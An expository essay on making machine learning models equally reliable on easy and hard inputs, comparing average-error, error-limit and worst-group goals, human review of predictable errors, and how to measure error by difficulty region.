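# Making AI Models Equally Reliable on Easy and Hard Inputs

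## Average error and error by region

In machine learning, uniform performance means that a model is about as reliable on rare and difficult inputs as on common and easy ones. Standard training minimizes average error, so a model can have an excellent average while regularly failing on some topics, users or kinds of problem. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to speech recognition systems, which are inaccurate for people with minority accents, and to medical diagnosis and autonomous vehicles, where failures on unusual inputs have serious consequences.

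Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x (a question, an image, a patient's record) and returns an answer. A training example pairs an input with its correct answer y. The loss, written ℓ(f(x), y), measures how bad the model's answer is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and its average over a set of inputs is the error rate. Language models mostly train on a smoother loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, because an algorithm can lower it through many small adjustments to the model.

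Average-case training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks from a class H of available models the one with the lowest mean loss over N training examples:

min over f in H of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The average loss gives each of the N examples the same weight, 1/N. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) restates the classical justification for minimizing this average. If the class H is not too rich for the amount of data, then the mean loss on the sample is close to the mean loss on new inputs from the same source, for all models in the class at once. The model with the lowest mean loss on the sample therefore has nearly the lowest mean loss in the class on new inputs, but this guarantee covers only the mean, not the loss in particular regions.

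### Regions and difficulty

A region is a set of inputs that share some property, such as a topic, a user group or a level of difficulty. Suppose that K regions divide up all the inputs without overlap, that region k holds a share pₖ of them, and that the model's error rate there is eₖ(f). The average error is then

e(f) = p₁e₁(f) + p₂e₂(f) + … + p_K e_K(f)

A model can fail on every input in a region with 1% of the inputs and still score 99% if it is perfect everywhere else. Minimizing average error also favors adding 50 points of error in that region if doing so reduces error on the other 99% of inputs by slightly more than half a point. The logarithmic loss softens this a little because it penalizes confident wrong answers more than hesitant ones, but the region's loss is still weighted by its share of the inputs. The problem grows when there are several requirements. Boero and colleagues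 note that each region may violate a different one, so that every requirement holds on average although no region meets all of them.

An input's difficulty is how likely it is to get a wrong answer, which depends on who is answering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave elementary questions to people and to 18 recent language models. People were least accurate on mathematical and reasoning questions (76% and 77%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The models came out in the opposite order, from 98% on mathematical questions down to 83% on images. Only the ordering is comparable, because the two question sets differed and the researchers had chosen questions that at least one model got wrong. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated (−0.64). Agreement among people didn't help to predict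 which questions would be easy for the models, which scored 89% on questions that all four human raters had solved and 93% on those that only three had. "Reliable on hard inputs" can therefore mean three things, depending on whether the inputs are hard for people, for one model or for a population of models.

### Why error is uneven

Some unevenness comes from the data, some from the model and some from the task itself. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is the part that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set. Bias is the systematic miss of the type of model in use. Noise is what remains for the best possible predictor. They model the error of group a, as its number of examples n grows, with a curve of the form

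αn^(−β) + δ

Only the first term shrinks with more data. The constant δ contains the remaining bias and the noise, and can differ between groups.

**Few examples.** A model's error is high in a rare region because it has seen few examples from it, and more examples from that region lower the error. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if 20% of the birthdays in a training corpus appear exactly once, a language model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model is more likely to be wrong about a birthday mentioned in a single obituary than about Einstein's, which appears many times. The bound applies to models with calibrated probabilities, meaning roughly that their confidence matches how often they are right, and a model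 can avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". More text reduces them only if it repeats the rare facts.

**Limited capacity.** A model can also fail to learn a region that appears often in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) recalled almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on a larger set of biographies, accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up 30% of the mixture, then jumped to 80% when they made up 40%.

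Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a knapsack problem. A model with limited capacity lowers its average loss most by using each unit of capacity where it reduces loss the most. Below some threshold, the next unit always reduces loss more on web text than on biographies, so minimizing average loss leaves no capacity for the biographies. Longer training barely helped, but a larger model did, as did a larger share for the biographies. Restating the facts more compactly, or keeping fewer of them so that each recurred more often, also worked. These models are tiny by current standards, but the same jump appeared at 6.9 billion parameters, and in the theory a larger model shifts the threshold but doesn't remove it.

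Sometimes a model's form, rather than its size, limits its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. In "she was out of her mind" and "he was out of his mind", the two words before "her" and "his" are both "out of", so the model must be wrong at least half the time on such a pair, however much text it trains on.

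*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions. A model can easily reach a low average loss by learning a rule that holds for 98% of the training data, but it then fails on the other 2%. Kelly and colleagues found a current example. In about 8% of the wrong answers they examined, the model had answered the familiar form of a question, such as by giving the textbook solution to a well-known riddle whose key condition had been changed. A language model assigned these labels, so the figure is approximate. Adding more data in the same proportions does little to change how much the shortcut lowers the average loss. Removing the shortcut requires enough examples where it gives the wrong answer to affect that average.

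**More steps.** If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently, and never repairs a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99 that is 95% for 5 steps and 38% for 95 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the task length at which success falls to a chosen rate s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

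For a success rate of one half, p = 0.99 gives about 69 steps and p = 0.999 about 693.

Real models depart from this pattern in both directions. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on written-out procedures made of basic arithmetic steps. Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. No single per-step success rate p fits both numbers, because a model that failed 37% of five-step tasks through independent slips would almost never finish 95 steps. The average mixes strong models with two that scored close to zero at every length, and many of the failures were missing answers or procedures that the model abandoned partway. Sinha and colleagues found instead that accuracy per step fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering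 did not show this effect. Larger models also completed longer tasks, even when smaller models did the single steps almost perfectly. So training and extra computation do reduce this kind of error, often by a lot. But as long as p is below 1, long tasks still fail more often than short ones, and the improvements move the difficult region to longer tasks.

**Irreducible error** is the error that remains for the best possible predictor because the input does not determine the answer. For example, if 70% of patients with identical records survive, the best possible prediction for each is survival, which is wrong 30% of the time. For a single input x, irreducible error is 1 − max P(y | x), or one minus the probability of the most likely answer. A region's irreducible error, Nₖ, is the average of this over the region. A model's excess error there is eₖ(f) − Nₖ.

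Changing the inputs can reduce Nₖ, but more examples or training cannot. When noise causes the gap between two groups, Chen and colleagues recommend measuring additional variables. For example, another blood test may distinguish patients whose records looked the same. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyzes linear regression on imprecisely measured inputs and finds gaps between groups that persist even with more data and a separate model for each group. It suggests repeating the measurements to estimate the noise.

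Some errors look irreducible but strictly are not. Kalai and colleagues mention requests to decrypt a message without the key. The input may well determine the answer, but no feasible computation finds it. They also list false training text, and a model trained on more of the same text only learns the falsehood better.

### Three goals

"The same reliability everywhere" could mean at least three things. In the notation above, they are:

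- Equal error: e₁(f) = e₂(f) = … = e_K(f).
- An error limit: eₖ(f) ≤ γ for every region k, where γ is a value fixed in advance.
- The lowest worst-group error: choose f to minimize maxₖ eₖ(f), the error rate in the region where the model does worst.

Many models may satisfy an error limit. In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) choose the one with the lowest average error. A region can also be a single example. In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) require the loss on every training example to stay below a set value. They warn that this may be impossible when the model's capacity is low or some labels are wrong.

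Take an invented case with two regions, A with 90% of the inputs and B with 10%, and four models to choose from.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Goal that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 4.8% | Lowest average |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 5.4% | Error limit of 20%, then lowest average |
| 3 | 9% | 12% | 9.3% | Lowest worst-group error |
| 4 | 15% | 15% | 15% | Equal error |

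Each goal selects a different model. Model 3's worst-group error of 12% is also the tightest limit γ that anyone could set here, because no model satisfies a lower one. Model 4 is worse than model 3 in both regions, which reflects a general result. Diana and colleagues point out that an equal-error model's error rate can never be lower than any group's error rate under a model with the lowest worst-group error. One can also equalize model 3's error rates by making some of its correct answers in A wrong until the error there reaches 12%. Whether equal error rates justify the extra errors depends on the use.

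The worst-case criterion comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in a 1939 paper treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of one decision problem. According to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*, the paper defined loss functions, risk functions and minimax rules, which make the largest risk (expected loss) as small as possible. Wald's *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945) has the criterion in its title. Wald's risk varies with the unknown state of the world, whereas the eₖ above vary with the region.

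Wald also proved that, under certain regularity conditions, a minimax rule has constant risk, so the rule with the lowest worst-group error also has equal error across groups. If one region has a higher error than the rest, accepting slightly more error elsewhere can usually lower it, until the errors are equal. In the table, the errors remain unequal because A's error is still three points lower than B's under model 3, and no available model lowers B's error by raising A's.

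Unequal noise is a common reason for this, and it raises the question of whether the goals should apply to eₖ or to the excess eₖ − Nₖ. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) construct a case with two data sources. One is free of noise, and the other is a fair coin, on which no predictor can get its loss below 0.25. Minimizing the worst raw loss optimizes only for the coin and leaves up to 0.21 of avoidable loss. The alternative is to minimize the worst regret, which is the loss beyond what the best available model would incur on the same source. This reduces the avoidable loss to 0.03. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) calls the same quantity "excess risk".

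## Choosing between equal error, an error limit and the lowest average

The three goals lead to different choices of model, so choosing a goal means deciding how much an error in one region matters compared with an error in another. Suppose, for example, that a developer can choose among three models, and that 90% of inputs are easy for these models and 10% are hard.

| Model | Error on easy inputs | Error on hard inputs | Average error | Goal that selects it |
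|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 3.9% | Lowest average |
| B | 8% | 8% | 8% | Equal error |
| C | 3% | 15% | 4.2% | Error limit of 20%, then lowest average |

Out of 1,000 inputs, model A gets 9 easy ones and 30 hard ones wrong. Model B gets 72 and 8 wrong, and model C gets 27 and 15 wrong. If all errors are equally harmful and the mix of inputs is known, it makes sense to choose the model with the lowest average error, which is model A. Replacing it with model B would add 63 errors on easy inputs to avoid 22 on hard ones.

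Now suppose that a hard error costs r times as much as an easy one. Counting in units of one easy error, the cost per 1,000 inputs is:

- Model A: 9 + 30r
- Model B: 72 + 8r
- Model C: 27 + 15r

Models A and C have the same weighted total at r = 1.2, and models C and B at r ≈ 6.4. Model A is therefore best below 1.2, model C between 1.2 and about 6.4, and model B above that. At r = 3 the totals are 99 for A, 96 for B and 72 for C, so the compromise is well below both extremes. Model A's lead is fragile, because it disappears once a hard error counts a fifth more than an easy one.

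Equal error rates don't by themselves improve a model's result in this calculation. A fourth model with 3% error on easy inputs and 8% on hard ones would do better than model B at every r, although its error rates are less equal. Of the three models, B does best at high r only because it has the lowest error on hard inputs. Its 8% error on easy inputs is the kind of loss that the levelling-down objection describes.

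A developer who cannot estimate r can set an error limit instead, but the limit still implies a value for r. Tightening the limit from 20% to 10% replaces model C with model B, which makes 7 fewer hard errors and 45 more easy errors per 1,000 inputs. The change is worthwhile only if a hard error is at least 6.4 times as bad as an easy one.

### Reasons to give the hard region more weight

Errors on hard inputs may do more harm than errors on easy ones. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, observes that users care most about avoiding rare but serious failures in fields such as law, medicine and finance. But harder inputs don't always have more at stake. A routine dosage calculation is easier than an obscure trivia question, yet getting it wrong can do more harm. When errors on easy inputs are the more harmful ones, r is below 1 and the argument favors model A.

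The mix of inputs may also change. If a fraction q of inputs are hard, the average error is (1 + 29q)% for model A, (3 + 12q)% for model C and 8% for model B. Model C has a lower average error than model A once q exceeds about 0.12, and model B has the lowest of the three once q exceeds about 0.42. Raising q has the same effect as raising r, because both give hard inputs more weight relative to easy ones. An attacker who can choose the inputs will choose only hard ones, and will succeed 30% of the time against model A, 15% against model C and 8% against model B.

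Even without attackers, the mix can depend on the model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, replace the fixed mix of inputs with one that people choose after seeing how a model behaves. Performance in use is then

Σₓ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of uses that go to question x when people have model f, and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They imagine a model that can do arithmetic and nothing else, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is right wherever the first one is. But if users conclude that it can do all mathematics, they will also ask it about single-variable calculus, and it will make more errors in use than the first. A test with a fixed mix would rank the two models the other way round.

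Gans describes another way for a test to get the mix wrong. If a bridge alternates between safe spans of 2 meters and dangerous spans of 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing it covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average length of the span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In Gans's model, the spans are gaps between the things an AI system knows, and a user's task is more likely to land in a wide gap than in a narrow one. An evaluation that counts every gap equally therefore understates the error that users encounter.

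The last reason is fairness between people. Someone who asks only hard questions gets wrong answers 30% of the time from model A, and other people's better results don't help them. A user who asks questions from both regions has an error rate between the two regional rates, so limiting the error in every region also limits it for every user. Equal error goes further by giving every user the same error rate, which is the published average.

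This supports an error limit more clearly than it supports equality. Suppose each user stays in one region. Moving from model A to model C halves the error for the tenth of users with hard inputs, from 30% to 15%, and raises it by 2 points for everyone else. Moving from C to model B lowers the error for that tenth by another 7 points but raises it by another 5 points for everyone else. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off users can still accept the second move, but that requires a much stronger priority than accepting the first.

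### Low stakes and high stakes

A cost ratio assumes that errors add up, so that enough easy errors always outweigh one hard one. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes when this is reasonable. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so that only average behavior counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Developers can then train on the inputs that arrive instead of anticipating every tricky one. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts, but the total harm in that time is small because each decision matters little.

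The formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions, ρ is the most that any single decision can lose, and k is the delay, in decisions, before developers can train on the results. The low-stakes goal is a total utility that falls short of a well-behaved model's by at most the order of

ρ k √T

When T quadruples, this allowance doubles, so the shortfall per decision halves. The product ρk is the damage the system can do before retraining. If that damage is large compared with everything at stake, the bound is useless because it permits a disaster. The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, satisfies a bound of this kind when the loss is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped. A neural network's loss is not convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold in that case but has no proof.

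Low stakes justify using an average, but not giving every error the same weight. Christiano averages utility, which already includes any difference in how bad errors are. A service could be low-stakes in this sense and still have r = 10, and model B would then have the best average utility. Retraining doesn't make error uniform either. If hard inputs remain a tenth of the total and developers keep minimizing the unweighted error rate, they will keep choosing model A.

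Christiano also warns that a series of low-stakes decisions can be dangerous as a whole. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small changes can make a situation worse. Good average performance protects only against harms that someone can measure and include in the average.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) defines a high-stakes setting as one with an ordinary measure of average performance and a kind of catastrophic failure that must never happen in use. Ordinary training can miss these failures because the inputs that cause them are rare, or come from changed conditions or an adversary. To have a 99% chance of no failure in a million independent decisions, a system needs a failure rate of about one in 100 million. None of the three models is close to that rate, so B's 8% being lower than A's 30% is not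 a good reason to choose B.

When one kind of error could be catastrophic, a limit on that error is a more natural goal than equal error. Ziegler and colleagues used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, sentences that injure a character in a story. One language model proposed the next sentence, and a second model rejected any that seemed to contain an injury. The final filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences in ordinary test data and wrongly rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. The researchers could accept many wrong rejections in exchange for very few missed injuries because the system could simply propose another sentence, and human raters thought the filtered stories were about as good as the unfiltered ones. The filter was still far from reliable enough for high-stakes use. Its miss rate was about 800 per million, and people who searched for failures kept finding them even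 after adversarial training.

### The case for errors in predictable places

The comparison so far assumes that no one corrects errors before they reach the user. The most serious argument against equal error is that people can catch errors if they know where to look. Suppose a perfect human reviewer checks and corrects the answers to all the hard inputs, which are a tenth of the total. Model A's remaining errors are on 1% of the easy inputs, or 0.9% of all inputs. Model C's are on 2.7% of all inputs, and model B's are on 7.2%. Model B's errors are spread evenly, so checking any tenth of its answers removes only a tenth of them. The reviewer would have to check 89% of model B's answers to reduce its errors to 0.9%.

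Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that "predictable performance may be worth a slight sacrifice in AI accuracy". In their model, a person either accepts the AI system's answer or solves the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a mistake costs β, solving the task alone costs λ in effort, and the person is then right with probability a. The person does best by accepting the answer whenever its probability of being correct is at least

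a − λ / (1 + β)

Suppose a person never makes mistakes (a = 1) and solving a task takes away half the value of a correct decision (λ = 0.5). If a mistake loses as much value as a correct decision adds (β = 1), the threshold for accepting the model's answers is 75% accuracy. With model A, the person accepts the easy answers, which are 99% accurate, and solves the hard tasks alone. The average value per task is 0.93 with model A, 0.92 with model C and 0.84 with model B. If a mistake loses nine times as much value (β = 9), the threshold rises to 95%. Model B's 92% accuracy is then too low on both easy and hard tasks, so the person solves every task alone, for an average value of 0.50. The average is 0.86 with model A and 0.68 with model C. In this setting, a larger penalty for mistakes makes the uneven model A more attractive, because the person can tell easy tasks from hard ones and the penalty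 also applies to errors on easy tasks.

Gans reaches a more general result. Someone who can see the bridge's spans will use the short ones and avoid the long ones, and so benefits from a bridge that a blind user would be right to refuse. In the formal model, using the system on a task is worth 1 − σ²/q, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and q is the user's tolerance for error. Not using it is worth 0. A blind user must decide from the average σ² alone. A user who sees σ² for each task gets the larger of 1 − σ²/q and 0. That payoff is a convex function of σ², so under these assumptions, spreading the same average error more unevenly never hurts such a user and can help.

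Training a model for this purpose has proved difficult. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximize the expected value of the team's decisions and tested them on four real datasets covering credit, reoffending and hospital deaths. The expected value, calculated from the classifiers' own probabilities, mostly rose. But when the researchers scored the actual decisions as right or wrong, the team did worse than with ordinary training on all four datasets and improved only on artificial data.

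Review is also never perfect. Let u be the share of errors on hard inputs that remain after review, because nobody flagged the input or the reviewer missed the mistake. If u is the same for all three models and review catches no easy errors, the costs become 9 + 30ru, 72 + 8ru and 27 + 15ru. The thresholds of 1.2 and 6.4 now apply to ru instead of r. The argument against equality therefore depends on how well people can find a model's errors. When a hard error costs 10 times as much as an easy one, model A is best only if review catches at least 88% of the errors on hard inputs. Model C is best if review catches between 36% and 88%, and model B is best below 36%.

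### How well people predict and catch failures

On elementary questions, expecting a model to fail where a person would is misleading, since Kelly and colleagues found that the categories harder for people tended to be easier for models. Experts' judgments of difficulty are a better guide in some fields. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether language models could predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, and the models were more accurate on the questions that human experts rated as less difficult and more feasible to predict. The models' own confidence ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones. A specialist reviewing predictions in a familiar field may therefore know which ones to check, but a member of the public using a general chatbot may not.

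People can also learn a model's weak spots from experience, but they learn slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. Participants did ten items of each task and saw the correct answer after each one. They adjusted their estimates of the assistant's accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule (the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence) prescribes. Participants who rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task also expected 3 to 4 points more at the start of the next. Some carry-over is sensible with a real model, whose abilities may well be related, but the study set the accuracy for each task separately. With model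 A, a long run of correct easy answers could make users trust its hard ones too much.

Vafa and colleagues showed people how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed their expectations about its answer to another, collecting 18,972 judgments. They then trained a small language model to imitate these judgments and used it to predict where people would rely on each of eight models. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best. For users who require 99% confidence, it matched them worst, because its successes made people too optimistic about its other answers. The differences at that level were small, with scores between 0.379 and 0.392, and real users see more than one answer. The models are also old. Still, the result suggests that more capable models are not automatically easier to use in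 the right places.

A surprising pattern of errors does not necessarily deter people from using a tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw a diagram-drawing tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as errors increased. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool whose abilities are unlike their own if its pattern of errors is clear, as with a calculator. However, average bids measure how much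 people want to use a tool, while targeted review requires them to use it in the right places.

Teaching can help people predict when a model will fail. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to predict GPT-3.5's failures, taught them descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and tested them again on the same questions. Eighteen improved, but there was no untaught group for comparison. Participants also got worse on four subjects, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. On questions about moral scenarios, their accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12%.

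Teaching also requires errors that fall into groups people can recognize. Stringham and colleagues measure this with a group's coverage (its share of all the model's errors) and its error ratio (its wrong answers divided by its right ones). In the invented example, model A's hard region has a coverage of 77% and an error ratio of 0.43. The real errors they studied were less concentrated. They sorted school mathematics problems by the skill required and looked for skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5. For GPT-3.5 they found five, which together covered 38% of its errors. For the stronger GPT-4o they found one, covering 11%, so a reviewer who checked only that skill would miss the other 89%. Other ways of grouping the problems might concentrate the errors more, and a lower threshold would cover more of them.

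Reviewers must then recognize wrong answers. Models rarely warn them. Kelly and colleagues recorded 5,823 failed responses, of which 95% were wrong answers and only 3% were refusals. In 40% of the cases where a model answered wrongly, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave people chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws. Those who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who saw sound reasoning, and omissions were harder to spot than contradictions or invented facts. Wout Schellaert, a co-author of Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study of difficulty and error, says in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution because people "cannot recognise incorrect results at different difficulty levels".

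Better signals from the model could make review easier. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge from a model's explanation how likely its answer was to be correct. People were too confident, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal probabilities, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) proposes using software to forecast properties of a model's behavior on each input, such as whether it would give the same answer again, and using the forecasts to decide which cases go to human review. Users would then no longer need to learn the pattern of errors themselves.

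Someone who prefers model A because its errors are predictable must assume that people or software find the hard inputs, that there are enough reviewers to check them, and that the reviewers recognize the mistakes. The pattern of errors must also stay the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out that users learn how reliable a system is over many interactions, and argues that updates should remain compatible with what they have learned. An update that lowers the average error but changes where errors occur can make that knowledge wrong. Someone who prefers model A without any review must assume that errors on hard inputs are at most 1.2 times as harmful as errors on easy ones, and that hard inputs stay below about 12% of the total.

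The case for model B also depends on demanding assumptions. Judged by total harm alone, B is the better choice only if an error on a hard input still does more than six times as much harm as one on an easy input after accounting for what review catches, or if hard inputs become much more common. Otherwise, its supporters must hold that reducing errors for the worst-served users justifies more errors overall. They must also assume that no model like C is available with an error rate on hard inputs that those users could accept.

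## Measuring how error changes with difficulty

The choice between models A, B and C relied on already knowing their error rates on easy and hard inputs. Measuring those rates takes five steps: choose a measure of difficulty, divide the inputs into regions by that measure, collect enough test questions in each region, have the model answer each question several times, and report the error rate in each region with its margin of error.

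### Choosing a measure of difficulty

One measure of difficulty is how hard people expect a question to be. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test 32 language models on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. For four of the five tasks, they looked for a countable feature that tracked people's expectations, such as the number of carried digits in an addition or the number of letters in an anagram. They converted each feature to a scale from 0 to 100 that estimates the percentage of people who would fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling a 16-letter word scores about 97. The scale doesn't depend on any model's answers, so users can apply it before they ask a model anything. But it reflects the expectations of mostly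 non-expert participants, who may misjudge what other people find hard.

Difficulty can be measured by how often people succeed, rather than by how hard they expect a task to be. Tuck and Verma (2025) did this in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, using the New York Times's Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. They had results from 10,000 players for each of 58 puzzles, and measured a word's difficulty as the share of players who missed it. The rank correlation between this share and how often models missed the word was 0.28 to 0.42, depending on the model family, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some words were easy only for people, such as "data", "loll" and "acai", which 83% to 91% of players found but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed. The comparison is imperfect because players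 could use hints.

Success rates from a few people are much cruder. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each original question and kept it only if at least three succeeded. A question that 75% of people can solve would be rejected about a quarter of the time, and all four people would solve it about a third of the time. This noise may partly explain why agreement among the four raters did not predict which questions the models found easy.

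How hard people find a question is a better guide to model errors within a task than between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that model accuracy generally fell as questions of the same kind got harder for people. Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of question and found that models did best where people did worst. A scale of human difficulty may therefore show which of two additions a model is more likely to get wrong, but not whether the model is more likely to make a mistake in adding numbers than in counting the objects in a photograph.

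A model's own failure rate over many attempts is the most direct measure of what that model finds hard. But using it to define regions is circular, since a region made up of questions the model often fails will have a high error rate by construction. The failure rate also has to be measured again for every new model. Asking models to rate the difficulty themselves takes less compute but doesn't work well. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had language models rate 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated with accuracy at only −0.185. They identified the very hardest problems, but the models were no more accurate on the quarter they rated easiest than on the next quarter.

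Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from a whole population of test-takers. In its two-parameter logistic form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88% when a = 1 and 98% when a = 2. An algorithm finds the values of all three parameters that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

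To choose which fifth of their questions to publish, Kelly and colleagues fitted this formula to 84,864 answers from 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Within each category, they divided the questions by difficulty and took the most discriminating ones. Results on this sample had a rank correlation of 0.97 with results on the full set.

The formula gives each model a single ability, so it cannot represent a model that is strong at mathematics and weak at reading images. It is also a poor tool for checking whether models are reliable on easy questions, because P approaches 1 as questions get easier. It therefore assumes that a sufficiently able model almost never fails a sufficiently easy question, which is the very thing in doubt. A four-parameter version removes this assumption:

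P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and d is a ceiling. With d = 0.97, even the ablest model fails 3% of the time. Plotting the raw error rate in each region next to the fitted curve is a simple way to see whether a ceiling is needed.

A developer who wants to tell users where they can trust a model needs a human measure of difficulty, because users have to recognize the easy inputs themselves. Someone who wants to predict where the next model will fail is better off with a measure based on many existing models.

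### Why one run cannot sort the questions

If a model has an 80% chance of passing each question in a 1,000-question test on every run, no question is harder than any other, and the model will fail about 200 of them on the first run. If the developer labels these 200 "hard" and the other 800 "easy", the model appears to have an error rate of 100% on hard questions and 0% on easy ones. On a second run, it will fail about 40 of the "hard" questions and 160 of the "easy" ones, so both groups will have an error rate of about 20%, which is the true rate.

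This effect, known as regression to the mean, can make a useless change look effective. If the developer had rewritten the instructions between the two runs, with no effect on the model, the new instructions would seem to have fixed 80% of the hard questions and broken 20% of the easy ones. The same caution applies to training methods that pick out hard examples by their errors.

More runs weaken the effect but don't remove it. If the model answers each of the 1,000 questions six times, it will get about 262 right every time and fail about 99 at least half the time, even though all are equally hard. The remedy is to sort the questions with one set of runs and measure error with another, or to sort them by something other than the model's errors.

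The same mistake can affect people's results. The raters in Kelly and colleagues' study answered 80.3% of the 315 candidate questions correctly and 90.8% of the 136 that the researchers kept. But the researchers used those same answers to choose the 136, so new raters would probably score somewhat lower on them.

Picking out the worst region has a similar problem. If a model has a 10% error rate in each of 20 regions and a developer tests 100 questions per region, the highest of the 20 measured error rates will typically be about 16%. This overstates the worst-group error by about six points, and the developer may spend effort on a region that is no worse than the rest. Testing a new sample from that region would show whether it is really worse.

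### How many questions a region needs

If a model's error rate in a region is e, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

No failures in 300 trials therefore bounds the error rate at about 1%. One failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

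If a region receives 1% of a system's traffic, collecting 300 of its inputs takes about 30,000 random draws. Targeted sampling, which draws the 300 inputs directly from the region, needs a hundredth as many labeled answers. It requires some way to recognize the region's inputs in advance, such as by their topic or language. If researchers write the questions themselves, those questions may differ from the ones users ask. Because targeted sampling over-represents rare regions, the developer must weight each region's error rate by its share of traffic to get the average error rate, as in the formula for e(f) at the start.

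Checking many regions takes more data per region. With 20 regions and a 5% risk of error on each bound, at least one bound is likely to be wrong. Keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing only 0.25% per region, which raises the number of trials needed without a failure from about 300 to about 600 per region. High-stakes use may require a model to fail less than once in 100 million decisions. Showing this would take about 300 million trials without a failure, so developers have to look for failures deliberately instead.

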